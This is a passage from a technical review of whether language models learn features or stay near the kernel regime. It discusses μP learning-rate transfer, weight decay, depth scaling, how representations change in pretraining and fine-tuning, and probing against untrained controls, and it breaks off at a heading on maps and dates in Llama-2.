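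where C, β and D are constants fitted to the data, and D is the estimated loss at infinite width. This supports the idea that the networks approach a limit, because the fitted loss levels off instead of falling forever. However, a standard theory that treats finite width as a small correction to the limit predicts β = 1 for every task. The measured exponents varied between tasks and were clearly different from 1, so this theory doesn't describe the networks late in training.

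A language model that departs from the limit may still learn features. The narrow networks in these experiments did, though less effectively. The departure mainly limits what a theorist can conclude about a finite model by studying an infinite one.

Vyas and colleagues caution that their results hold for a fixed training time and don't cover limits in which time and width grow together. This limitation matters for recent models, whose developers often increase the training data along with the number of parameters, but it matters less within the GPT-3 family because all eight models trained on the same number of tokens.

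### Where transfer breaks down

Most of the tuning experiments in *Tensor Programs V* used small models, and the GPT-3 experiment didn't check whether the transferred learning rate was the best one for the large model. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) tested this with 24-layer transformers of widths 128, 512 and 2,048. The largest had 1.2 billion parameters, and each model trained on about 33 billion tokens.

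In the basic setup, the best learning rate for the narrowest model was also best for the other two. This remained true with several popular activation functions and, after a standard adjustment to the rate, with batches four times larger or smaller. But each learning rate tested was four times the next, so the test would have missed a modest shift in the best value. Lingle also ran an experiment with up to 10 billion parameters and 190 billion tokens, and concluded that transfer gives nearly optimal learning rates in most settings.

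For comparison, Lingle trained SP models of the same widths. Their best learning rates were about 0.016, 0.004 and 0.001, so the best rate fell in proportion to 1/n. Under Adam, this is the scaling that lets an SP network's hidden layers learn equally at every width. The best rate may fall faster than 1/n, because 0.001 was the lowest rate tested.

In some variants, the best learning rate for the narrowest model did not transfer to the wider ones. One failure involved the trainable weights in the normalization layers. Another occurred when attention scores were divided by √128 instead of 128. Lingle kept the length of the attention vectors at 128 in all the models, so this change only multiplied the scores by a constant of about 11, which in theory shouldn't prevent transfer. With this scaling, transfer returned when Lingle used more precise numbers and averaged over three runs. At a width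 of 128, rounding errors and random variation can therefore hide the behaviour that the theory predicts.

Weight decay is a bigger problem for the theory. AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is a constant. μP makes η proportional to 1/n in the hidden layers, so the decay there weakens as the model gets wider. Independent weight decay avoids this by multiplying each weight by 1 − λ.

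In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson and colleagues (2025) argue that independent weight decay is a central cause of successful transfer. In models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, learning rates transferred well under μP only with independent decay. Transfer was poor with standard decay in longer runs, and fell between the two with no decay.

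A simplified calculation shows how weight decay, rather than μP, could come to determine the relative size of updates. Suppose each step moves a weight by η in a random direction and then shrinks it by a small fraction d. If w is the weight's typical size, w² gains η² per step and loses about 2dw². These balance when w = η/√(2d), after which each step changes the weight by a fraction η/w = √(2d) of its size. With independent decay, d = λ, so this fraction doesn't depend on the width or the learning rate. With standard decay, d = ηλ, so the fraction falls like 1/√n under μP.

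Whether standard or independent decay keeps feature learning steady depends on alignment. If the weight changes stay fully aligned with a layer's inputs while the weights themselves act like random ones, the relative effect on each unit is √n times the relative change in the weights. That relative change should then fall like 1/√n, as it does with standard decay. If alignment fades until the weight changes also act like random ones, the relative change should stay constant, as it does with independent decay. The success of independent decay therefore suggests that alignment fades in long runs. Haas and colleagues found little sign of this, but their measurements covered only about 2,000 batches.

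Lingle's results fit this account only partly. The best learning rate transferred without weight decay, but not with independent weight decay at one fixed strength. Training instabilities in the larger models may explain that failure. The best combination of learning rate and weight decay did appear to transfer.

Kosson and colleagues agree that the models learn features, and that transfer works because models of different widths learn them at a similar rate. The dispute is about what keeps the rate similar. If it is weight decay, successful transfer is no longer good evidence for μP's account of how wide networks train.

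### Lazy layers in deep networks

Adding layers can also make each layer lazy. The residual stream of a deep transformer is a sum over layers, much like the sum over units in a wide network. Suppose a network has L layers and multiplies each layer's output by 1/L^α before adding it to the stream. If training changes the stream by about 1 and the layers' contributions all point in the same direction, each layer contributes a change of about 1/L. Its output before scaling therefore changes by about L^α/L. With α = ½, this is 1/√L, which vanishes as the network gets deeper, whereas with α = 1 it stays of order 1 at any depth.

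In the first case, the stream still changes, so the network as a whole learns features by the minimum definition. But each layer changes so little that its output is nearly a linear function of its weight changes, and adding layers helps less than it could. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey and colleagues (2025) propose CompleteP, a rule that uses α = 1 to avoid this.

The researchers compared CompleteP with plain μP, which has no rule for depth, and with α = ½. In transformers with 32 layers, the validation losses were 2.286 for CompleteP, 2.302 for plain μP and 2.326 for α = ½. With 179 layers, the losses were 2.330, 2.386 and 2.417. They estimated that CompleteP saved 11.8% of the computation that plain μP needs at 32 layers and 34.4% at 179. CompleteP also had the lowest loss when models trained on 200 tokens per parameter, a far higher ratio than GPT-3's 1.7.

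The advantage grows with depth, as one would expect if laziness were the problem, though a difference in loss doesn't measure how far each layer moved. These results also weaken the case for α = ½. That scaling is mathematically convenient because theorists get the same limit whether they take width or depth to infinity first, but it can still be a worse way to train a real transformer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so some of them may have been fairly lazy even if its final representations changed a lot.

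### Finite networks as approximations

Many theorists assume that a practical neural network approximates an infinite one. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to a computer simulation that divides space and time into small steps. Smaller steps take more computation but bring the simulation closer to the continuous process. Under this hypothesis, making a network wider or deeper similarly brings it closer to the infinite one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it.

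The comparisons across widths support the hypothesis, and so does a further experiment in *Tensor Programs V*. The researchers trained four-layer GPT-3-style transformers under μP on GPT-3's own data, with widths from 256 to 32,768 and the same hyperparameters at every width. Except for a brief period early in training, wider models always matched or outperformed narrower ones, as expected if narrowness only adds error. However, the researchers had the resources for only one run per width.

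According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Vyas and colleagues found a possible example when they trained image networks repeatedly on data in which half the labels were wrong. Some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wide ones. But this is a special case, and stopping the wide networks earlier might give them the same benefit, so it is poor evidence against the hypothesis for language models, especially those trained on most of their text only once.

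It is harder to say which infinite network a language model approximates. If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the amount of data stays fixed, the model can fit the training set perfectly, so this limit can't explain how performance improves when parameters and data grow together. Simon and colleagues suggest that theorists may need limits in which both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The limit can also depend on which parts of a transformer are enlarged.

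A further problem in judging GPT-3 is that a lazy network can also approximate an infinite one, even under μP. The lazy network in Vyas and colleagues' study of bias used μP's scaling but multiplied the output by a large constant, so its units moved very little at every width. Agreement between widths therefore doesn't show how far a model's representations have moved.

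## How much do representations change in pretraining and fine-tuning?

Pretraining changes the representations of open language models considerably, and some of the most abrupt changes come in the first thousand steps. Fine-tuning on a few dozen to a few hundred examples seems to change them much less, and a kernel method can often match fine-tuning. But that kernel comes from the pretrained weights, so it already includes whatever the model learned in pretraining.

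Since GPT-3's weights are not public, the direct evidence comes from models whose developers published copies saved during training, called checkpoints. These models include BERT, the OLMo-2 models from the research institute AI2, and the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and a width of 5,120, about as big as the second-largest GPT-3 model.

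### Following a model through pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's representations use. They fed passages of web text to OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints and recorded the last layer's representation of the final token in each passage. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies in direction i, then

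effective rank = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and 1.2 when one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

The models' loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank of their representations changed in three stages. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still warming up, and the early checkpoints produced repetitive text that ignored the context. It then grew two- to threefold, and finally shrank again as the variance concentrated in the main directions. Pythia models of very different sizes went through the same stages, as did the intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have begun a second cycle of growth and shrinkage late in its training.

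Effective rank, like CKA, depends only on the centred feature kernel, so it would keep its initial value in the kernel regime. These results therefore show that the kernel changed, but not by how much. For example, if all the variance lies in one direction and training moves 6% of it evenly into 5,000 others, the effective rank rises from 1 to 2.1, while CKA between the old and new kernels stays above 0.999. The two- to threefold growth is also measured from the low point after the collapse, not from the untrained network.

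Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the directions with the most variance can be misleading. Removing the top ten from the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters barely changed its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. Accuracy went from 89.6% to 89.3%. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 20.2%, no better than guessing. CKA is dominated by the largest directions, as described earlier, and this result shows that the weakness matters in real language models.

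Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, included the untrained network. They studied the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters at 19 checkpoints, from step 0 to the last step, 143,000. For each of 96 long documents, they calculated two numbers at every layer except the last:

- Document distinguishability is the squared distance between the document's average representation and the average for the other documents, relative to the spread of the document's own tokens.
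- Document dimension is the effective number of directions in which the document's own tokens vary. It is less sensitive than effective rank to a large number of tiny directions.

Both numbers depend only on inner products between representations, so both would stay fixed in the kernel regime.

In the deeper layers of eight fully trained models from five families, the two numbers fell in the same small region, which Song and colleagues call the working phase. At step 256, almost none of the measurements from the second half of Pythia's layers were in this region. At step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, the vast majority were. The researchers interpret this as a phase transition, but EleutherAI published no checkpoint between those two steps, so the change may have been gradual between them. The result also comes from a single training run.

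The untrained network's deeper layers were in the same region. They left that region during training and later returned, so a researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints by these two numbers might have concluded that little had changed.

To tell the two states apart, Song and colleagues estimated a coefficient for how strongly each layer's change to the numbers continues the previous layer's change. The coefficient was 0.29 in a large group of untrained networks and about 0 in the eight trained models. In Pythia, it started at the untrained level and dropped to near 0 between training steps 256 and 512.

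The researchers made 156 untrained controls by replacing the weights inside the trained models' layers with random numbers while keeping the trained word vectors. When the random weights were small, the tokens of each document mostly became nearly identical in the deeper layers, and when they were large, documents usually became hard to tell apart. Only 8 controls ended up mainly in the working phase, so trained word vectors alone do not produce the geometry of a trained model.

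### What the representations come to encode

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, tracked how closely representations correspond to words and their contexts. At each checkpoint, Conklin ran 256,000 Wikipedia sentences through the models and labelled each representation with its token, and with the pair and the triple of neighbouring tokens that the token belonged to. Representations are disentangled with respect to a set of labels if those with different labels lie in separate regions. The results are averages over all layers, so they don't show which layers changed most.

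In five BERT models trained from different random weights, the representations of different tokens moved into separate regions within the first 100,000 of 2 million steps. After that, each token's representations spread out according to context, and the regions for single tokens began to overlap while those for pairs and triples became more distinct. This second process took up most of the training. The first BERT checkpoint came after 20,000 steps, so these models can't be used to study the earliest changes.

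Conklin also studied five Pythia models with 410 million parameters, using closely spaced checkpoints starting at step 0. Within the first 1,000 steps, their representations contracted into a smaller part of the available space. At that point, about 75% of the structure was unrelated to any of the three kinds of label. The representations then expanded as tokens separated, and slowly adjusted to context. The Pythia models' representations contracted again late in training, but the BERT models' did not.

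Comparing trained models of different sizes roughly tests the prediction that wider models change less. The Pythia models that Conklin compared range in width from 128 to 5,120, and the larger ones separated pairs and triples of tokens better. The larger Pythia models are also deeper, but among BERT models of different sizes, greater width improved this separation and greater depth did not. This weakly suggests that wider models were not approaching the kernel limit, since their representations should then have looked more like those of random networks. However, wider random networks might also separate pairs better, so the comparison would need an untrained control at each size.

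### How much depends on the text

Comparing a trained model with its step 0 checkpoint shows that training changed it, but not that the change reflects anything about language. In Göring and colleagues' experiments, image networks changed about as much when they memorized shuffled labels as when they learned correct ones.

The growth and shrinkage of effective rank may depend on few properties of the text. Li and colleagues reproduced similar stages in simplified models. They attribute these stages to cross-entropy training when some tokens are much more common than others and the model has fewer units than vocabulary entries. Shuffling all the words in a corpus would preserve the token frequencies, so a model trained on the resulting meaningless text might go through the same stages.

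Li and colleagues also related the stages to what the models had learned by comparing each Pythia model's predictions with those of a simple lookup method. This method finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts what came next there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 72% of these stretches were at most four tokens long. Agreement with the lookup method peaked towards the end of the expansion, but accuracy on the questions rose mainly during the contraction that followed. This suggests that the models first learned short-range patterns and later learned to use longer contexts. But many things change during training, so a match in timing doesn't show that the change in geometry caused the improvement.

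The growing separation of token pairs and triples is better evidence of learning from language. In shuffled text, the previous word would provide no information about the next one, so encoding the previous word would not improve a model's predictions.

Conklin also compared 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Models that devoted more of their representation to pairs and triples of tokens after pretraining were better, once fine-tuned, at judging whether a passage answers a question (a correlation of 0.41). Those that devoted more to single tokens were slightly better at judging sentiment (0.25). The reported significance levels are too optimistic because the analysis treats 125 fine-tuned models as independent, although they came from only 25 pretrained ones.

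### The argument from transfer

The usefulness of pretraining gives an indirect reason to think that representations change. As Yang and Hu argued, pretraining would be wasted in the kernel limit, yet it plainly helps real models. If fPT is the function a network has learned in pretraining, fine-tuning in this limit on new examples z₁, …, zₘ produces

fFT(x) = fPT(x) + b₁K(x, z₁) + … + bₘK(x, zₘ),

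where the coefficients b depend on the errors that fPT makes on the new examples, and K is still the kernel of the untrained network. If an engineer also replaces the output layer, fPT disappears from the formula and nothing remains of pretraining.

Under the kernel account, fPT can be a better starting point than a random function, but only if the new task is nearly the same as the old one. Suppose a network has learned to output +1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the new task reverses the labels. A network with units that detect sentiment could adapt by flipping the signs of its output weights. In the kernel limit, however, pretraining makes the task harder, because the pretrained network's output has to change by 2 on every review, while the output of a network that starts at 0 has to change by only 1. The kernel correction is proportional to these initial errors,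 so after fitting the same examples, the pretrained network's errors on new reviews are also twice as large.

The same problem arises with smaller changes of task. Two tasks might both require a network to recognize eyes in photographs, but in the kernel limit this overlap doesn't help transfer from one task to the other unless eyes affect the correct answer in the same way in both.

Another objection is that some combinations of units do change in the kernel limit. The combination that forms the output moves by about 1, as calculated earlier. But this direction contributes only about 1 to the inner product of two representations, which is of order n for n units. At GPT-3's width, that is less than 0.01% of the total. A new output layer trained by gradient descent would hardly use this direction, though a researcher who knew it could amplify it and recover the old output.

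*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) helps to separate the effect of a good starting point from that of good representations. The paper fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters and a width of 768. Some of the experiments attached a new output layer, which discards fPT. With 64 labelled examples per class, the model still classified the sentiment of film reviews with 85.6% accuracy and sorted questions into six types with 86.8%.

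If pretraining had left the kernel unchanged, this accuracy would have to come from a random network and at most 384 labelled sentences. Such a network starts with a random vector for every word, so nothing makes "superb" more similar to "great" than to "dreadful". A good starting point can't explain the result, and it's hard to see how a random kernel could. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from pretraining.

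The transfer argument is convincing against the exact kernel limit, but it doesn't show how far a finite model is from that limit. A model whose kernel changed only moderately could also benefit from pretraining.

Few-shot prompting changes no weights, so this argument does not apply to GPT-3's few-shot results. One could argue that a fixed kernel would have needed far more text than GPT-3 was trained on to do as well, but that is a separate claim about how efficiently kernels learn.

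### A kernel that describes fine-tuning

Malladi and colleagues mainly tested whether fine-tuning behaves like a kernel method. They used the usual NTK formula, but with gradients calculated at the pretrained weights instead of random ones. They compared this kernel with ordinary fine-tuning on 14 language tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class and five random selections of examples.

In most of the experiments, they also added a prompt. For sentiment, they added "It was ___" after each review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. This turns the task into the kind of problem RoBERTa was pretrained on, so the model can keep its original output layer. The table shows accuracy on five tasks with 64 examples per class and SGD.

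| Task | Prompt, no fine-tuning | Prompt, fine-tuned | Prompt, kernel | New output layer, fine-tuned | New output layer, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 79.0% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 53.1% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 51.2% | 72.8% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 54.4% |
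| Whether a sentence implies or contradicts another, or neither (SNLI) | 49.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% | 61.9% | 50.1% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 27.4% | 93.2% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 81.9% |

With a suitable prompt, the kernel came close to fine-tuning on many tasks. With a new output layer, the gap was usually larger.

A kernel can match the accuracy of fine-tuning without describing how the network changed, so the researchers also tested whether a linear approximation around the pretrained weights accounted for most of the improvement, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same during fine-tuning. The second test partly concerns the representations, because the kernel is computed from the gradients of the network's output, and the gradients with respect to the output weights are the values of the last hidden layer.

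They report that the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks and that 8 of these showed kernel behaviour. These counts depend on thresholds that Malladi and colleagues chose by hand:

- The kernel solves a task if it reaches at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. With SGD and 64 examples per class, three tasks miss this mark on average.
- The straight-line approximation passes if it achieves at least half of the improvement.
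- The kernel counts as fixed if its average relative change is below 2. An entry that falls to zero has changed by 1, and one that triples has changed by 2, so a kernel could pass while changing a great deal.

How kernel-like fine-tuning is varies widely between tasks. For film reviews, with Adam and 64 examples per class, the straight-line approximation raised accuracy from 79.0% to 88.6%, and fine-tuning raised it to 89.3%, so the approximation accounted for 93% of the improvement. It accounted for only 40% on QNLI and 26% on SNLI.

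Malladi and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about wide networks. It assumes that, given a suitable prompt, a pretrained model gets better at a task as its width grows, with the slope of its loss on every example approaching zero. Fine-tuning then needs to change the model very little, and in the limit of infinite width it provably behaves like a kernel method. A task with a new, random output layer can't meet this condition, because the model starts with large errors however wide it is. The theorem covers both GPT-style and BERT-style models, though the experiments used only RoBERTa.

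The choice of prompt also mattered, as the theorem would suggest. On the task of sorting questions, the prompt was little more than a blank and a colon, and the kernel did much worse than fine-tuning. The kernel also did poorly on the sentiment tasks when the researchers reduced the prompt to a blank.

But the theorem doesn't explain every result. RoBERTa had a lot left to learn on RTE, where it was barely better than chance before fine-tuning, yet the kernel nearly matched fine-tuning. On SNLI, the kernel did badly even though the model started well above the 33% expected from guessing. Malladi and colleagues call the behaviour of such tasks a mystery.

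Whether fine-tuning is lazy depends on the training procedure as well as the model and the task. On news topics, the kernel did almost as well as fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuning did not meet the conditions for kernel behaviour. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task in a kernel-like way, but the rate that worked best was higher.

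The kernel's disadvantage also grew on 10 of the 14 tasks when the number of examples per class rose from 64 to 512, although often by less than a point. On MNLI, a task similar to SNLI, it grew from 8.3 to 11.0 points.

Developers of chat models fine-tune on far more data than the few-shot experiments with RoBERTa used. Li and colleagues examined openly available 8-billion-parameter models based on Meta's Llama at several stages after pretraining. Training on example answers and on human preferences spread the representations over more directions, while reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers concentrated them in fewer. The few-shot results are therefore a poor guide to how much this later training changes a model.

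### How lazy fine-tuning can reuse learned features

Language models can learn features in pretraining even if their fine-tuning is kernel-like. Pretraining can change the slopes used in a straight-line approximation, so an approximation around the pretrained weights can differ from one around random weights.

A very simple network makes this clear. Suppose

f(x) = w₁v₁x₁ + w₂v₂x₂,

where the w's are hidden weights and the v's are output weights. Both hidden weights start at 0.1. Pretraining uses only the first input and raises w₁ to 1. An engineer then sets both output weights to zero and fine-tunes the network on a new task. At this point, the output has no slope with respect to the hidden weights, and its slopes with respect to v₁ and v₂ are w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. The kernel is therefore

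K(x, x′) = w₁²x₁x₁′ + w₂²x₂x₂′ = x₁x₁′ + 0.01x₂x₂′.

Before pretraining, the kernel gave both inputs the same importance, but now it gives the first input 100 times as much as the second. Fine-tuning has to raise v₁ to 1 to give the first input a total weight of 1, but it would have to raise v₂ to 10 to give the second input the same weight. If either input could explain a handful of training examples, gradient descent would rely mainly on the first. Fine-tuning can therefore benefit from the feature that pretraining learned even when it is entirely lazy, with the hidden weights fixed.

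Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse larger networks of this kind and find two forms of lazy fine-tuning. In one, the network relies more on the inputs that mattered in pretraining. It fits the new examples while minimizing the sum of βFT²/|βPT| over all inputs, where βPT and βFT are the total weights on an input after pretraining and after fine-tuning. In the other form, it minimizes the sum of βFT², and pretraining makes no difference. This happens, for example, when the initial weights are very large.

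The transfer argument rules out a kernel that stays fixed during pretraining, but the kernel could still stay fixed during fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues' results fit this possibility. A kernel taken from the pretrained weights reached 81.9% accuracy at classifying questions, even with a new output layer. If the kernel had also stayed fixed during pretraining, it would have been the kernel of a randomly initialized network.

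Fine-tuning can also refine or replace features. Anguita and colleagues show a trade-off between relying on pretrained features and preferring solutions that use only a few inputs, a preference typical of feature learning in the networks they study. A network can't maximize both, but an intermediate regime has some of both advantages. They find that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers help a network reach this regime.

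To test this, they pretrained an image network on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating the experiment with 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning. The last layer used fewer directions after fine-tuning and largely kept to those from pretraining, as expected if the network was refining existing features. They also tested transformers on modular addition, but not on language. The theory shows how lazy fine-tuning can depend on learned features, but not how often this happens in large language models.

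## What does probing show?

Probes can recover a lot of information from trained language models, including grammar, positions in a board game and the locations of cities. But they can also recover a lot from random networks, so a high score alone is not evidence of feature learning. When researchers ran the same test on an untrained control, the trained model usually did better, by between almost zero and more than 20 percentage points.

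### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's representations. To find out whether a network represents parts of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it and saves the representation h of each word at one layer. A linear probe then calculates a score for each label (noun, verb and so on),

scores = Ah + b,

and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Gradient descent adjusts A and b but leaves the network alone. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly in sentences it was not trained on.

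To predict a quantity such as latitude, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. A nonlinear probe has its own hidden layer.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the input. Random networks often preserve the input. An untrained language model gives each word its own random vector, so a probe can memorize that the vector for "dog" belongs to a noun, and thus learn some grammar that the network hasn't learned.

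A ridge regression probe's prediction for a new input depends only on the training labels and the inner products between representations, which are the entries of the feature kernel multiplied by n. If training left the kernel unchanged, the probe would score the same before and after training, so a difference in score between a trained model and an untrained control is evidence that the kernel changed. Yang and Hu's argument about pretraining applies here too, since a linear probe is in effect a new output layer on frozen representations.

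### Grammar in untrained networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before transformers. The best model combined a network that predicted the next word with one that predicted the previous word, both trained on 63 million sentences. The control was an LSTM with random weights. The probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

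The experiments used 45 parts of speech and 1,327 "supertags" as labels. A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, for example as a verb that needs an object. The table also gives the accuracy of a simple rule that assigns each word its most frequent label.

| Labelled sentences used | Label | Most frequent label | Untrained, first layer | Trained, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
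| All (about 50,000 in the dataset) | Part of speech | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 10% | Part of speech | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| All | Supertag | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 10% | Supertag | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | Supertag | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the trained network's part-of-speech accuracy was only 3 points higher than the untrained network's. With 1% of the data, it was 20 points higher, and the untrained network did worse than the simple rule.

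Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the untrained network were memorizing combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. They tested this by training probes to identify a nearby word from a single representation. Probes on the untrained network did this better than probes on any trained network. Training had therefore made the exact words harder to recover, even though it made grammar easier to read.

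Their results also show why a control should have the same architecture as the model. After training on 63 million sentences, a network that processes text only from left to right, as GPT-3 does, reached 84.9% on supertags. This was slightly below the score of the untrained network, which had the advantage of processing text in both directions. With 1% of the labels, the trained left-to-right network scored 14 points higher than the untrained one.

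Random networks can do well on practical tasks too. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) built three kinds of random sentence encoder, which turn the vectors of a sentence's words into one long vector. The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results, and the other two are random recurrent networks. Wieting and Kiela compared the best random encoder with two trained ones on ten tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence implies another. InferSent, which learned from labelled sentence pairs, scored 1.7 points higher than the random encoder on average. SkipThought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points lower, though it used older word vectors.

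The trained encoders had a clearer advantage when word order mattered. A probe using SkipThought's encodings correctly classified whether two clauses of a sentence were in their original order 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the best random encoder. But the random matrix was best at preserving which words a sentence contained, with a probe accuracy of 97.1%, against 93.5% for InferSent and 79.9% for SkipThought.

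The random encoders also improved with size. When Wieting and Kiela increased the length of the sentence vector from 4,096 to 24,576, one encoder's accuracy at classifying questions rose from 87.9% to 92.2%, above InferSent's 90.8%. A random network computes many new combinations of its inputs, and having more of them makes it more likely that a flat boundary can separate the classes. The random control for a model as wide as GPT-3 should therefore be equally wide, and its probing accuracy might be very high.

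Wieting and Kiela's encoders were not fully untrained, because they started from word vectors that other researchers had trained on large collections of text. Much of what training adds may already be in those vectors, so the small gaps don't mean that training adds little.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a different check, which keeps the trained network and changes the labels. In their control task, every distinct word gets a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always be an adverb. Nothing about English grammar helps with this task, and a probe can only solve it by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define

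selectivity = (accuracy on the real task) − (accuracy on the control task).

They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model also built from LSTMs. On its first layer, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate at labelling parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the control task, where the labels are random, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network.

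They also replaced ELMo's LSTM layers with random ones, keeping the trained word vectors. The table shows the results for a linear probe.

| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control-task accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer was hardly more accurate than the random network, but the control task suggests that the two probes worked differently. Individual words were harder to recognize in the second layer, so its probe probably relied less on memorizing them. The accuracy gap between ELMo and the random network was larger when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, with 89.7% for ELMo's first layer and 79.9% for the random network.

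Even the random LSTM had a selectivity of 20.6, so selectivity doesn't replace the untrained control. It mostly measures how much a probe depends on memorizing words, not whether training created what the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, which may be true, but a random network can also encode it.

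Some researchers dispute the method itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task treats "love" as always a noun or always a verb, whereas English uses it as both. The ideal model for such a task only memorizes, so the task may be a poor comparison for one that requires context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that steers the language model with a prompt. The probe scored 74.5% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

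*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to probes of two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predicted which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by 0.284 and 0.263 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but both of the study's controls keep the trained model, so they don't measure the effect of training.

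### Board positions in a game model

The clearest gap between a trained model and an untrained control comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, with 8 layers of width 512, to predict legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3" from 20 million random games, with no rules or description of the board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

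The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" has an error rate of 47%. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe that is right 80% of the time is weak evidence that the model learned to represent the board, because a linear probe reaches most of that accuracy on the untrained control network, which preserves some information about the moves. The nonlinear probe is much better evidence, because its extra flexibility barely helped on the untrained network.

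Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. They used the same trained model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right up to 99.6% of the time. A small gap between a trained model and its control can therefore mean that the researcher probed for the wrong property, even though training had an effect.

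The untrained control is less convincing. The probe on a random network was only 34% to 37% accurate, whereas guessing the most likely colour for each square at each move was right 61.8% of the time. A working probe should at least match that guess, so the gap between the trained and random networks is probably closer to 38 points than to 63.

Both teams also changed the model's representations so that the probes read a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding a probe's direction to the representations. When they flipped a disc this way, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors relative to the new board, compared with 2.72 without the change. So the model uses the information that the probe reads.

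Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained on Othello moves. They report that an unsupervised method matched the models' representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models learned very similar board features. Because the method uses no labels, the accuracy can't come from a probe that learned the task from them. The similarity between models is weaker evidence of feature learning, because wide random networks of the same design also have nearly identical feature kernels.

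The Othello results show that training a model to predict the next item in a sequence can create a representation that a probe could not read before training. But the model is tiny, and representing the board may help predict moves in a game with exact rules more than any one feature helps predict ordinary text.

### Maps and dates in Llama-2

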